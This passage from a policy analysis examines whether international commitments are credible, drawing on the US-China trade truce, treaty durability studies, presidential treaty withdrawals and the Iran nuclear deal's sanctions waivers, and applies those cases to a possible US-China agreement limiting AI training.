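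China fell behind early, reaching 54 percent of its year-to-date target by the end of June 2020 and ending the year at 59 percent. The additional purchases due in 2021 were more than 60 percent larger than those due in 2020, so it could not catch up. Purchases of some products fell much further short. China bought 39 percent of the promised cars, trucks and parts and 18 percent of the promised aircraft, engines and parts, according to GTR's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact*.

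Bad faith is only one possible explanation for the shortfall. The pandemic slowed world trade weeks after the signing (ABC17 News, *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump*). The target was also implausible. Gregory Daco, then chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, told GTR when the deal was signed that meeting the target would mean more than doubling American exports to China.

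Yet the deal's halt on new tariffs held through 2020 and 2021. In the 18 months before the deal, each country had put new tariffs on more than half of its imports from the other, and average tariffs between them had risen to about 20 percent. Bown, writing in The Diplomat (2022), called the halt in escalation probably the deal's biggest benefit. A new tariff would have been easy to see and easy to punish, since the other government could have answered with one of its own.

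The purchases were also easy to monitor, because governments publish trade figures every month. But China fell short and never suffered the loss of R that the test assumes. Trump did not want to declare his own deal a failure in an election year, the Biden administration inherited the shortfall and imposed no penalty, and Washington opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, nearly four years after the deadline.

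### A truce with expiry dates

The trade truce has lasted through repeated renewals. It began in Geneva in May 2025, when the two governments cut the tariffs they had imposed on each other that spring. U.S. tariffs had reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods.

| Agreed | New expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025, Geneva | August 2025 | Additional tariffs fell to 10 percent on each side for 90 days |
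| August 11, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | Trump extended the pause hours before it ended |
| October 30, 2025, Busan | November 10, 2026 | The two leaders agreed on wider terms for a year |
| September 23, 2026, Washington | January 10, 2027 | Bessent announced another two months |

AFP's *Trump extends China tariff truce by another 90 days* (2025) could not report the August extension until the last afternoon before the deadline. In 2026 Bessent announced the next extension seven weeks before the deadline, but China did not publish its own measures until November 9, the day before the deadline, according to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026).

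By then the truce covered much more than tariffs. According to Reuters, China had waived export controls on critical minerals and suspended penalties on 27 American firms and port fees on ships linked to the United States. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Washington extended its own suspensions, including that of a rule applying export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

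The short dates are a form of staging. Each government gives up its trade weapons for a few months at a time and can take them back at the next deadline, so it risks little by extending once more. Short dates also let both sides tolerate partial compliance. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, yet he extended the truce, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

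The truce's weakness is that it settles very little. Bessent said he had explored a "bigger deal" in place of "a series of smaller things", but did not commit to finishing one by January. After the September summit the two sides proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, but they had not finalized the plan by early November, and the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen ended without any tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). A two-month extension is little help to a company that must plan ten years ahead to decide whether to build a factory. An AI limit on the same terms would have the same weakness, and each laboratory would keep its staff, chips and plans ready for the day the limit expired.

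### When another quarrel spreads

In late September 2025, with the truce still in force, the Commerce Department extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, a rule unrelated to tariff rates. On October 9 Beijing answered with broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. During a dispute over port fees, China also sanctioned five American-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. At the Busan meeting at the end of the month, the two governments suspended most of these measures. The suspensions expire on the same day as the tariff pause.

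The test for credibility can show when linkage is worth this risk. Suppose an AI deal standing alone has a 95 percent chance of surviving each period. Then δ is 0.855 and p × R is 2.95, just short of a temptation of 3. Suppose the governments then tie it to a trade deal worth half as much, with a 10 percent chance each period that a trade quarrel ends both. The value per period rises from 1 to 1.5, but the chance of survival falls to 85.5 percent, and p × R falls to 2.50. If the trade deal were worth as much as the AI deal, p × R would rise to 3.34 and the promise would hold.

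So linkage helps only when the added issue is valuable compared with the trouble it brings. Linking trade to the AI dialogue could therefore help or hurt. Trade is worth a great deal to both countries, but they quarrel about it constantly, including over AI chip restrictions and the licences that Washington grants for some sales.

### When a court denies the power behind a deal

Trump built most of his 2025 tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. No earlier president had used it for tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize them.

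The ruling removed tariffs that Washington had already used as a bargaining tool. At Busan, Washington had agreed to cut one set of these tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent. The ruling abolished the remaining 10 percent and ended Washington's power to restore the rest under the emergency law. China had promised soybean purchases and other concessions partly in return for relief that a court now gave it without conditions. The New York Times noted that the decision put a series of recent American trade deals in doubt, according to TLB's *Media Roundup*.

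Trump immediately used another law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, to impose a general 10 percent tariff on imports. Section 122 allows tariffs of at most 15 percent for 150 days, and only to deal with certain international payments problems. Government lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to trade deficits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The administration has also said it intends to use Section 301, which covers unfair trade practices. When Beijing extended the truce in November, it said it was watching those plans and would adjust its own tariffs accordingly.

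The truce survived the loss of its legal basis on the American side. Beijing had never relied on that law to make Washington keep its promises, and both governments could still threaten each other with export controls and other tariffs. In one respect, the ruling made American promises more believable. A president who could raise tariffs from 34 to 125 percent within days could offer little assurance that he would not do it again. The remaining laws limit the rate or duration of tariffs, or require an investigation first.

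A deal that restricts American companies would be more exposed to legal challenge. To keep a promise to Beijing about AI training, a president would have to impose limits on private laboratories, and any of them could sue. The emergency law covers property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, so it would be a doubtful basis for stopping an American company from training its own model in its own data center. The president would need another statute, probably one that Congress wrote before anyone trained such models.

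It is uncertain how the Court would read such a statute. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues wanted to require clear permission from Congress for any power of great economic and political importance, including in foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority decided the case without that requirement, and the three dissenters thought it should not apply to foreign affairs laws.

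The Court has sometimes upheld a president's deal, as it did in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) with Jimmy Carter's settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. It also upheld an order under that settlement suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran, although no statute expressly authorized the order. It found that Congress had broadly accepted presidential settlements of this sort. In the tariff case, however, the majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

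Litigation would also take time. The first emergency tariffs were imposed in February 2025, and lower courts left them in force until the Supreme Court ruled a year later. An AI deal that rested on doubtful legal authority could therefore restrain American laboratories for a year or more before a judge released them, while China held back its own.

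## How ratified agreements hold, and how presidents leave them

A president who wants an AI limit to outlast lawsuits and elections can ask Congress or the Senate to approve it. In the test for credibility, approval should raise C, the penalty for breaking a promise. The deal with a 75 percent chance of surviving each period failed that test because p × R was only 1.04, while the temptation was 3. With the other values unchanged, C would have to reach 3.92 for the deal to pass, almost twice the value of the deal's whole future to the state. If a breach were certain to be detected, a C of 0.92 would be enough.

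### What codification adds

Lawyers and political scientists often describe how binding an agreement is along three dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use "hard law" to mean precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret and apply. An agreement can be hard on one dimension and soft on another. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is soft on all three. Governments often choose softer forms even when they want to cooperate, because hard law takes longer to negotiate and limits what they can do later.

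Delegation to a third party can increase the consequences of a breach even when that party has no enforcement power. In March 2002 George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. The ruling established a breach, which no one could do for the unwritten nuclear cuts of 1991. But a tribunal also needs continuing support from the governments it judges. The United States later blocked the appointment of new members to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Neither Washington nor Beijing accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so a tribunal with authority over their AI programs is very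 unlikely.

Domestic law matters more for a promise that private companies have to carry out. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had violated a ratified treaty by not telling about fifty Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. President Bush told state courts to comply with the judgment. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the president's order bound the state, because Congress had never made such judgments enforceable at home. Texas executed José Medellín that August, so the United States broke a ratified promise that its president wanted to keep.

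A treaty that capped AI training could fail in the same way. Unless its text took effect directly as American law, Congress would need to pass a statute before any court could enforce the cap against a laboratory. Congress did this for the Montreal Protocol in 1990, when it wrote a phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals into the Clean Air Act.

The effort of winning approval may also change what other governments believe about the president. Lisa Martin, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that a treaty works as a signal because only presidents who mean to keep a promise will go to the trouble of finding 67 votes in the Senate. This effort does not raise C, because the president has already made it by the time the temptation to cheat arrives, and breaking the promise does not add to it. Approval may also help a deal survive an election, since a treaty usually needs votes from the party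 that could win the White House next. In the test, that benefit appears in δ, the weight on the future.

### How long treaties last

Hathaway has argued that treaties are less reliable than agreements approved by both houses of Congress. Many treaties need a second vote before they become domestic law, and she thinks presidents can leave them more easily. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compared how long the two forms last.

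The State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of the agreements that bind the United States, and a companion guide lists the agreements removed since the previous year. Nyarko used them to follow 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012. Only 5 percent were treaties. A fifth of all the agreements ended during the period, after 7.3 years on average.

That average understates how long agreements last, because it leaves out the ones still in force in 2012. Survival analysis, a method from medical research, avoids the problem by estimating the risk that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Nyarko's main model has the form

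h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the risk at age t, h₀(t) is a baseline risk, x stands for an agreement's characteristics, and β measures how much each raises or lowers the risk. The comparison controlled for the signing president, the subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate.

Treaties lasted longer in every version. When the president's position in the Senate was weak, a treaty had about 27 percent of the yearly risk of ending that a comparable executive agreement had (β = −1.315, e^(−1.315) ≈ 0.27). When the president's position was strong, the figure was 31 percent (β = −1.171). The gap fits Martin's theory that a treaty is a stronger signal when votes are harder to find. But it is small, and Nyarko calls this part of the evidence preliminary because no president in those years could have passed a treaty without votes from the other party.

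Nyarko illustrates the result with a defense agreement that Ronald Reagan's administration might have signed with Mexico. It would have had about a 14 percent chance of ending within the period as a treaty, and about 40 percent as an executive agreement. The study also gives figures of 15 and 50 percent, but those are cumulative hazards, meaning yearly risks added together. Converting each hazard H to a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H) gives 14 and 39 percent. The treaty estimate depends heavily on the model, because only 1 percent of the defense agreements were treaties.

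Nyarko explains in a summary that the study mainly compares treaties with congressional-executive agreements. Earlier studies found that presidents made only 5 or 6 percent of agreements on their own authority. *Treaties in Force* does not identify these, so Nyarko assumed that they were the shortest-lived and removed the agreements that ended soonest, up to a tenth of the total. Treaties still lasted longer than the remaining agreements. The study therefore compares two forms that both have legal force and, as a rule, some backing from Congress. *Treaties in Force* never includes non-binding understandings such as those from Lima and Shenzhen, so the study cannot show how much less durable they are.

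If the risk is spread evenly over thirty years, these estimates give an executive agreement a 98.3 percent chance of surviving each year and a treaty 99.5 percent. With the base values, p × R is 3.84 for the executive agreement and 4.28 for the treaty, both above the credibility threshold of 3. Either form would be good enough for an AI limit expected to last as long as an ordinary agreement. But ordinary agreements cover food aid, taxes and military supplies, which few presidents campaign against.

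### Whether duration measures commitment

Many agreements end because the governments planned it that way. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko counts every such ending as a breakdown. The United States and Taiwan concluded four food aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, each with its own list of goods and quantities. *Treaties in Force* would show these as a series of short-lived agreements, although the cooperation never broke down.

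Koremenos argues that a short term can make a promise more credible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent division would have given the growing producers a reason to break it, but all of them could accept one that they would renegotiate after a few years. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent by 1983, and the cooperation continued. In a random sample of international agreements, Koremenos found that American executive agreements were far more likely than treaties both to cover matters with an uncertain future and to have an end date.

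The uncertainty about AI is at least as great as it was about coffee. A permanent cap on compute would give each government more reason to leave as the cap went out of date. A cap that both sides had to renew every few years would weaken that motive, but it would also give either side regular chances to refuse.

*Samsons or Methuselahs?* (Swaine 2019) raises a different problem. *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other side may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only the first reflects badly on American reliability. Agreements that a government violates or ignores can also stay on the list for decades.

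Swaine also doubts that foreign governments care much about Senate approval. The usual examples of such concern are two nuclear arms agreements with Moscow, SALT II in 1979 and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002. In both cases American senators, not Moscow, insisted on a treaty. In 2002 Washington proposed parallel pledges and Russia asked for a binding text, but it did not ask for a Senate vote. Beijing may likewise care whether an AI agreement binds the United States but not which American procedure produced it.

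Nyarko's evidence is still useful despite these objections, because controlling for subject and partner removes some of the obvious differences between treaties and other agreements. It shows that treaties stay in force longer, but not that the treaty form is the reason.

### Selection and the IMF's Article VIII

Governments tend to join agreements they already expect to keep, so a good compliance record may mostly reflect who joined rather than what the agreement changed. Researchers call this selection, and the best-known dispute about it concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. A country can belong to the IMF for decades before accepting, so researchers can compare members that have made the promise with those that have not.

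Beth Simmons made that comparison in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). Governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for the state of their economies. She concluded that the legal commitment helped hold them to the policy.

Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF had encouraged countries to accept the article only once they seemed ready to comply, so acceptance might just pick out governments that would have complied anyway. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured causes of both joining and complying, and found that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year that this result depended on strong assumptions. When they matched countries that had accepted with similar countries that had not, they found an effect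 close to the original one. They also pointed out that a treaty can both select willing governments and restrain them.

In the test's terms, if a treaty mainly selects countries already inclined to comply, its members comply because their T is small, not because of C. Such a treaty is still valuable when many countries can join one by one. It would be much less valuable for AI, where a limit needs both leading countries. If either found the temptation too great, it would stay out and the limit would fail.

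### How presidents leave treaties

The American Constitution sets out how the country enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter recognized the government in Beijing and gave Taiwan a year's notice that the United States would end their 1954 defense treaty. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that the president needed legislative consent to end a treaty the Senate had approved. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court sided with Carter.

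The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty ended, and no majority agreed on a reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for Congress and the president to settle. Lewis Powell disagreed with them but thought the case premature, because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the substance, relying on the president's power to recognize foreign governments. The decision left the law unsettled, which in practice has favored presidents.

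| Agreement | What it did | Senate | Notice required | US notice | US exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Limited defenses against long-range missiles | 88–2 | Six months | December 2001 | June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 93–5 | Six months | February 2019 | August 2019 |
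| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory | Approved in 1993 | Six months | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Set up national pledges to cut greenhouse gases | Never submitted | One year, and none in the first three years | November 2019; January 2025 | November 2020; January 2026 |

The Senate did not vote on any of these exits. The ABM and INF treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and each government judged for itself whether that had happened. Leaving under such a clause is lawful, so a party that leaves openly faces almost none of the legal penalty that ratification was supposed to add. The political penalty was also modest in 2002. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

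Members of Congress have tried to resist treaty withdrawals. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In 2019 Congress required the Trump administration to tell it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The administration did not do so, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power.

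In December 2023, Congress passed a stronger law that bars presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites an earlier argument by Bradley and Goldsmith that a president's authority to withdraw would be "much less certain" under a law like this. They also thought courts would be more likely to hear a case over withdrawal, which fits Powell's view in 1979 that courts should wait for Congress to act. No president has tried to leave NATO, so the law is untested.

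Still, the ABM Treaty was in force for almost thirty years and the INF Treaty for thirty-one. Reagan wanted missile defenses, and in 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based systems. Senator Sam Nunn objected that the Senate had approved a narrower text, and Congress refused to fund tests that the older reading prohibited. Opponents of the new reading could defend the text the Senate had approved and enforce it through a vote on funding, which they could not have done with a summit statement.

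### What notice periods can do

A notice period makes a government that wants to leave keep its promise for some months more, which lowers T for an open exit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes two ways exit clauses should encourage countries to join. The right to leave insures them against a bad outcome, and a long notice period protects them from a partner's sudden exit.

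Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but its terms kept the country in until November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election. The United States was out for 107 days before it rejoined under Joe Biden. The Senate had never approved the agreement, so the delay came entirely from the exit clause. The second withdrawal took only a year because the three-year bar on giving notice had expired. The clause did more to preserve membership than policy, since Trump's first administration stopped working toward the American emissions target long before it could leave.

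An exit clause can fail in other ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would be free of the treaty the next day. Many governments still do not recognize that withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

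A state may also prepare during the notice period for withdrawal. The INF Treaty banned flight tests of certain missiles but allowed research on them, and the United States tested a ground-launched missile sixteen days after the treaty ended. An AI laboratory could similarly collect data, write code and install chips during a notice period, then start a previously prohibited training run the day after it ends.

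Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a limit on AI training. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data center. The fastest large data center so far took about four months to build, so members that had to wait much longer than that before resuming might lose their lead to the outsider. Four months is rather short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau collected in 2010.

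A long notice period also protects whichever member is slower to resume. If American companies kept their training teams together during a pause and Chinese companies did not, or the reverse, four months might not be enough for the slower side. The threat from outsiders favors a shorter period, and Finke gives priority to that threat in setting the figure. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The United States and China could come close to that position if together they controlled the supply of advanced chips.

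### The price in time

Governments have been slow to codify rules on military AI. They took up autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2013 and agreed to start developing international rules on November 21, 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, so governments could sign one in 2028 at the earliest, fifteen years after they took up the issue. They have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

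Much of that delay comes from the forum, which works by consensus among more than 120 countries. Two governments can move faster. The Senate approved the INF Treaty less than six months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed it, and New START took about twenty months from the opening of talks to the Senate's vote. But the negotiators of those treaties could draw on decades of earlier work on counting missiles and warheads. American and Chinese negotiators have no comparable agreement on how to measure a training run.

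Twenty months would still be a long time for AI. At the growth rate in Gan's model, the stock of computing power increases about tenfold in that time, so a cap that looked strict at the first meeting might look very different by the time the Senate votes.

Presidents have largely stopped seeking Senate approval for international agreements. According to Nyarko, the Senate approved only 19 treaties during Barack Obama's presidency, the lowest number for any president since Gerald Ford. Bradley and colleagues point out that many of the most consequential American commitments are now non-binding.

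The ozone agreements suggest a way to codify a rule before anyone knows the right numbers. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no binding cuts and mainly committed governments to research. The Montreal Protocol added cuts two years later, and it lets the parties vote to tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers, without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could work in the same way, fixing a procedure in law and leaving the compute threshold to a technical body. Finke notes, however, that ozone depletion was slow enough for governments to start without limits, and AI development may not be.

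### Whether China can bind itself

China has no court that can overrule its leadership and no opposition party that can win an election. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that unchecked power can be a handicap for a ruler. English kings often broke their promises to lenders. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament more control over the crown's finances, lenders had better reason to expect repayment, and government debt rose from about £1 million to almost £17 million in nine years. By this reasoning, Xi Jinping has a harder time making believable promises because nobody in China can make him keep them.

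On paper, China's rules for leaving a treaty are stricter than America's. Its constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to both ratify and abrogate treaties. But the Communist Party controls both the committee and the courts, and in 2017 the country's top judge, Zhou Qiang, urged officials to resist the idea of judicial independence.

China's record on binding agreements varies with what is at stake. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, but in 2016 it rejected a ruling under the convention against its claims in the South China Sea. The following year a foreign ministry spokesman described the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong, a registered treaty, as a historical document with no practical significance. Territory and political control were at stake in both cases. In ordinary trade disputes, China has usually changed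 the measures the WTO ruled against, although sometimes more in form than in substance.

Outside evidence can partly take the place of courts. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned by the Montreal Protocol, were rising again. A year later a team using air samples from South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Beijing inspected factories and punished illegal producers without a court having to order it, and emissions from the region soon fell back. The evidence came from stations that China did not control, and Beijing had the power to discipline its own companies. It could probably discipline AI laboratories as effectively, with less risk of losing to them in court than an American president would face, but air samples cannot reveal a secret training run.

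Continuity of leadership also helps. Xi has led China since 2012 and removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, so he may have to keep his own promises for years. Renshon and colleagues found that people attach part of a country's reputation to its leader, so Xi's own record should be more informative than that of a president about to leave office.

However, a leader who stays in office can still change his mind. Xi defended China's zero-Covid policy for almost three years, then abandoned it within a few weeks in late 2022. Removing the term limit also weakened one of the few domestic penalties he might face. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that leaders of one-party states can make credible threats when other members of the elite can remove them. Her argument applies less to Xi the more secure he is.

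Xi will not be in power indefinitely either. The pause under Plan A would end in 2040, when he would turn 87, and he has not named a successor. Even if China's leadership stayed the same, a new American president could end the deal for both sides by leaving it.

China also has a reason to avoid binding itself tightly, even if it could. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives up a chance to bargain for better terms later when it accepts an agreement that is hard to leave. It will therefore ask for a larger share of the benefits or an easier exit. Finke puts Chinese AI models about seven months behind American ones on average. If Beijing expects to close that gap, it should prefer short agreements and brief notice periods. American leaders who expect AI to widen their lead have the same reason to keep exit easy,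 and both governments can expect to gain ground at the same time.

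## Relief by renewable waiver for Iran, Cuba and China

Governments often lift a penalty in exchange for another state's restraint. American presidents usually do this with a waiver, a decision not to apply a sanction, tariff or other restriction that stays in the law. A waiver can bring relief within days, while repeal needs a majority in both houses of Congress and may take years. But a state that gives something up in return has to judge how long the relief will last.

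### How a waiver works

Under a renewable waiver, Congress imposes a penalty by law and lets the president suspend it for a fixed term. A 2017 law on Iran, published on GovInfo, follows the usual pattern. The president may waive its sanctions case by case, for at most 180 days at a time. To renew a waiver, he must make a new determination and report to Congress at least 15 days before the current waiver expires, according to LegalFix's *§ 9411. Presidential waiver authority*. He may renew it as often as he likes, but if he doesn't, the penalty applies again.

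Congress can thus keep a penalty in law and leave the president to take the blame for relief. The state that receives the relief bears the risk that a waiver won't be renewed. Suppose a waiver lasts 120 days and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of going through. The relief then has about an 86 percent chance of lasting a year (0.95³) and about a 21 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.95³⁰). Real renewals are not independent, as this calculation assumes. A president who has renewed once will probably do so again, so most of the risk comes with a new president.

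### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran, the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain, Germany and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. American officials estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

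Nobody signed the Iran nuclear deal, and the State Department told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. A treaty had no chance in the Senate. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen".

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, passed in May 2015, gave Congress a say in the deal. It barred the president from waiving statutory sanctions during Congress's review, which lasted 60 days. Congress could then block the relief, but only with a resolution that survived a veto. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 needed. The deal went ahead although majorities in both houses opposed it.

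President Obama revoked several sanctions that earlier executive orders had imposed. He could not revoke the ones that Congress had written into law, so he waived them.

| Law | Whom it threatened | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1245 of the defense act for fiscal year 2012 | Foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, including for oil | Every 120 days |
| Iran Sanctions Act, 1996 | Companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas | Every 180 days |
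| Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, 2012 | Insurers of Iran's state oil and tanker companies, among others | Every 180 days |
| Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act, 2012 | Companies that dealt with Iran's energy, shipping and shipbuilding industries | Every 180 days |

These are secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for trade that their own countries allow. Section 1245 was the most powerful. It required the president to assess whether countries had cut their purchases of Iranian oil over the previous six months, and banks from countries that had not could lose access to the American financial system, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2018) explains.

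In October 2023, eight years after the parties formally adopted the deal, the American administration was to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws. Until then, Iran's sanctions relief would depend on the president signing waivers every few months, and even after that, lasting relief would depend on Congress.

### What the inspectors found

No relief could begin until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps. By January 2016 Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed centrifuges and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this on January 16, and the waivers took effect the same day.

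Inspectors then monitored the enrichment plants with cameras and electronic seals. They also followed Iran's uranium from the mines onward and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed its own supply of uranium and parts. If Iran refused access to an undeclared site, a commission of the eight parties could order it by five votes. The process could take at most 24 days, and Iran, Russia and China together could not block the order.

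The IAEA reported every quarter that Iran was keeping the main limits. Iran twice exceeded its 130-tonne ceiling on heavy water in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and shipped heavy water abroad to get back under it. On May 9, 2018, the day after Trump announced the American exit, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, again said that Iran was carrying out its commitments.

Critics also objected that the deal's main limits would expire after ten to fifteen years, that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and that inspectors had little access to military sites. In April 2018 Israel published documents, taken by its agents from a Tehran warehouse, that showed how much Iran had concealed about its weapons program before 2003. None of this proved a breach of the limits, but it gave opponents reason to think Iran would wait for them to expire.

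### How the United States left

The Review Act required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. The Trump administration certified both points in April and July 2017. That September, the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) described how the United States could end or change its participation through the deal's own procedures or through the Review Act. In October Trump refused to certify that the relief was proportionate, which did not require him to claim that Iran had cheated. Congress then had 60 days to restore the sanctions by a simple majority under fast-track rules, but did not do so.

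Trump renewed the waivers in January 2018 but warned that he would not do so again unless the European parties agreed to tougher terms. On May 8, four days before the 120-day waiver was due to expire, he announced that the United States was leaving the deal, without using its dispute procedure. Companies had up to 180 days to wind down their business with Iran, and all the sanctions were back by November 5.

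Under the credibility test, Trump had little reason to stay in the Iran deal. He thought it harmed the United States, so its future value to him (R) was zero or less, and the penalty for leaving (C) was small because the deal was not binding. Better inspections in Iran could not have changed R or C. They raise the chance of detecting Iranian violations, but the United States left openly.

A binding treaty would have raised C a little, but presidents have left binding treaties too. A law repealing the sanctions would have made a bigger difference, since Trump would then have needed Congress, or another source of legal authority, to bring them back. But the majorities that opposed the deal in 2015 would not have passed such a law.

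Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the American exit, while the European parties tried to preserve its trade. Its breaches then came in steps:

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300-kilogram limit, then the 3.67 percent limit |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Cut back the inspectors' access |
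| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent |
| June 2025 | Held about 441 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further |

Iran presented these steps as a lawful response to the American exit, and at first said it would reverse them if the relief returned. It retaliated in stages, much as states can make concessions in stages. But the research on advanced centrifuges gave its engineers knowledge that no later agreement could remove.

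President Biden tried to rejoin the deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president. American negotiators could not give one because Biden, like Obama, could not bind his successor. The talks broke down in 2022 over this and other issues.

### Firms that stayed away

Some of the relief worked quickly. Iran's crude oil exports roughly doubled within a year, since buying a cargo of oil takes a few weeks and commits the buyer to nothing afterwards. Iran's economy grew by more than 12 percent in the Iranian year that ended in March 2017.

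Business that depended on years of relief recovered much less. Boeing and Airbus agreed to sell Iran Air about 180 aircraft, but by the time Trump left the deal Airbus had delivered three and Boeing none. The French oil company Total signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of the South Pars gas field, a project worth up to $4.8 billion, but had spent less than €40 million by May 2018. Because American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, Total said then that it would withdraw unless Washington gave it specific protection from sanctions, and it left that summer.

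Most large European banks refused to return to Iran. The French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. In May 2016 John Kerry, then secretary of state, met bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business with Iran was now allowed. Stuart Levey, chief legal officer of HSBC and a former US Treasury official, replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that his bank did not intend to do any new business involving Iran.

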